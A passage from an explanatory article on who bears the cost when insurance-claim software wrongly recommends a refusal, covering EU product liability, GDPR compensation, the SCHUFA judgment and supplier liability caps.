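If the city had bought the controller in 2025, the new directive would apply only if the update counted as a substantial modification that in effect created a new product. Lawyers could argue about that for years. A city can reduce the problem with contracts that require suppliers to accept responsibility for their updates.

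### Who pays for a wrong refusal

Someone who has lost only money can't claim under the product liability directive, which covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

Suppose the software that misread the plumber's report recommends refusing a €40,000 claim, and a handler approves the refusal in 20 seconds. The owner borrows the money for repairs at 9% interest, which costs €3,600 in the first year. A court later finds that the policy covered the leak.

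The insurer has to pay the €40,000, because the policy is its contract with the owner. It can't send the owner to the software supplier instead. National law determines whether it must also cover the €3,600. The handler probably won't have to pay personally, since employers are usually liable for such mistakes.

The owner might also have a claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress. The insurer must have caused the harm by breaking a data protection rule, not just by making a wrong decision. It would break one, for example, by treating a 20-second approval as human review and then refusing a proper review. If the handlers nearly always follow the supplier's recommendation, the owner could try to use the SCHUFA judgment against the supplier too. That would be harder if the supplier only processes data on the insurer's instructions.

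The insurer can try to recover its costs from the supplier, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. For example, the cap might equal a yearly fee of €200,000, while one fault makes the software wrongly refuse 50 claims of €40,000 each. The insurer would then owe claimants €2 million, but it already owed most of that under the policies, so its real loss is the interest, legal costs and staff time needed to reopen the cases. Before signing, the insurer should work out what one fault could cost across all the claims the software handles in a month, and require the supplier to keep the records needed to find those claims.
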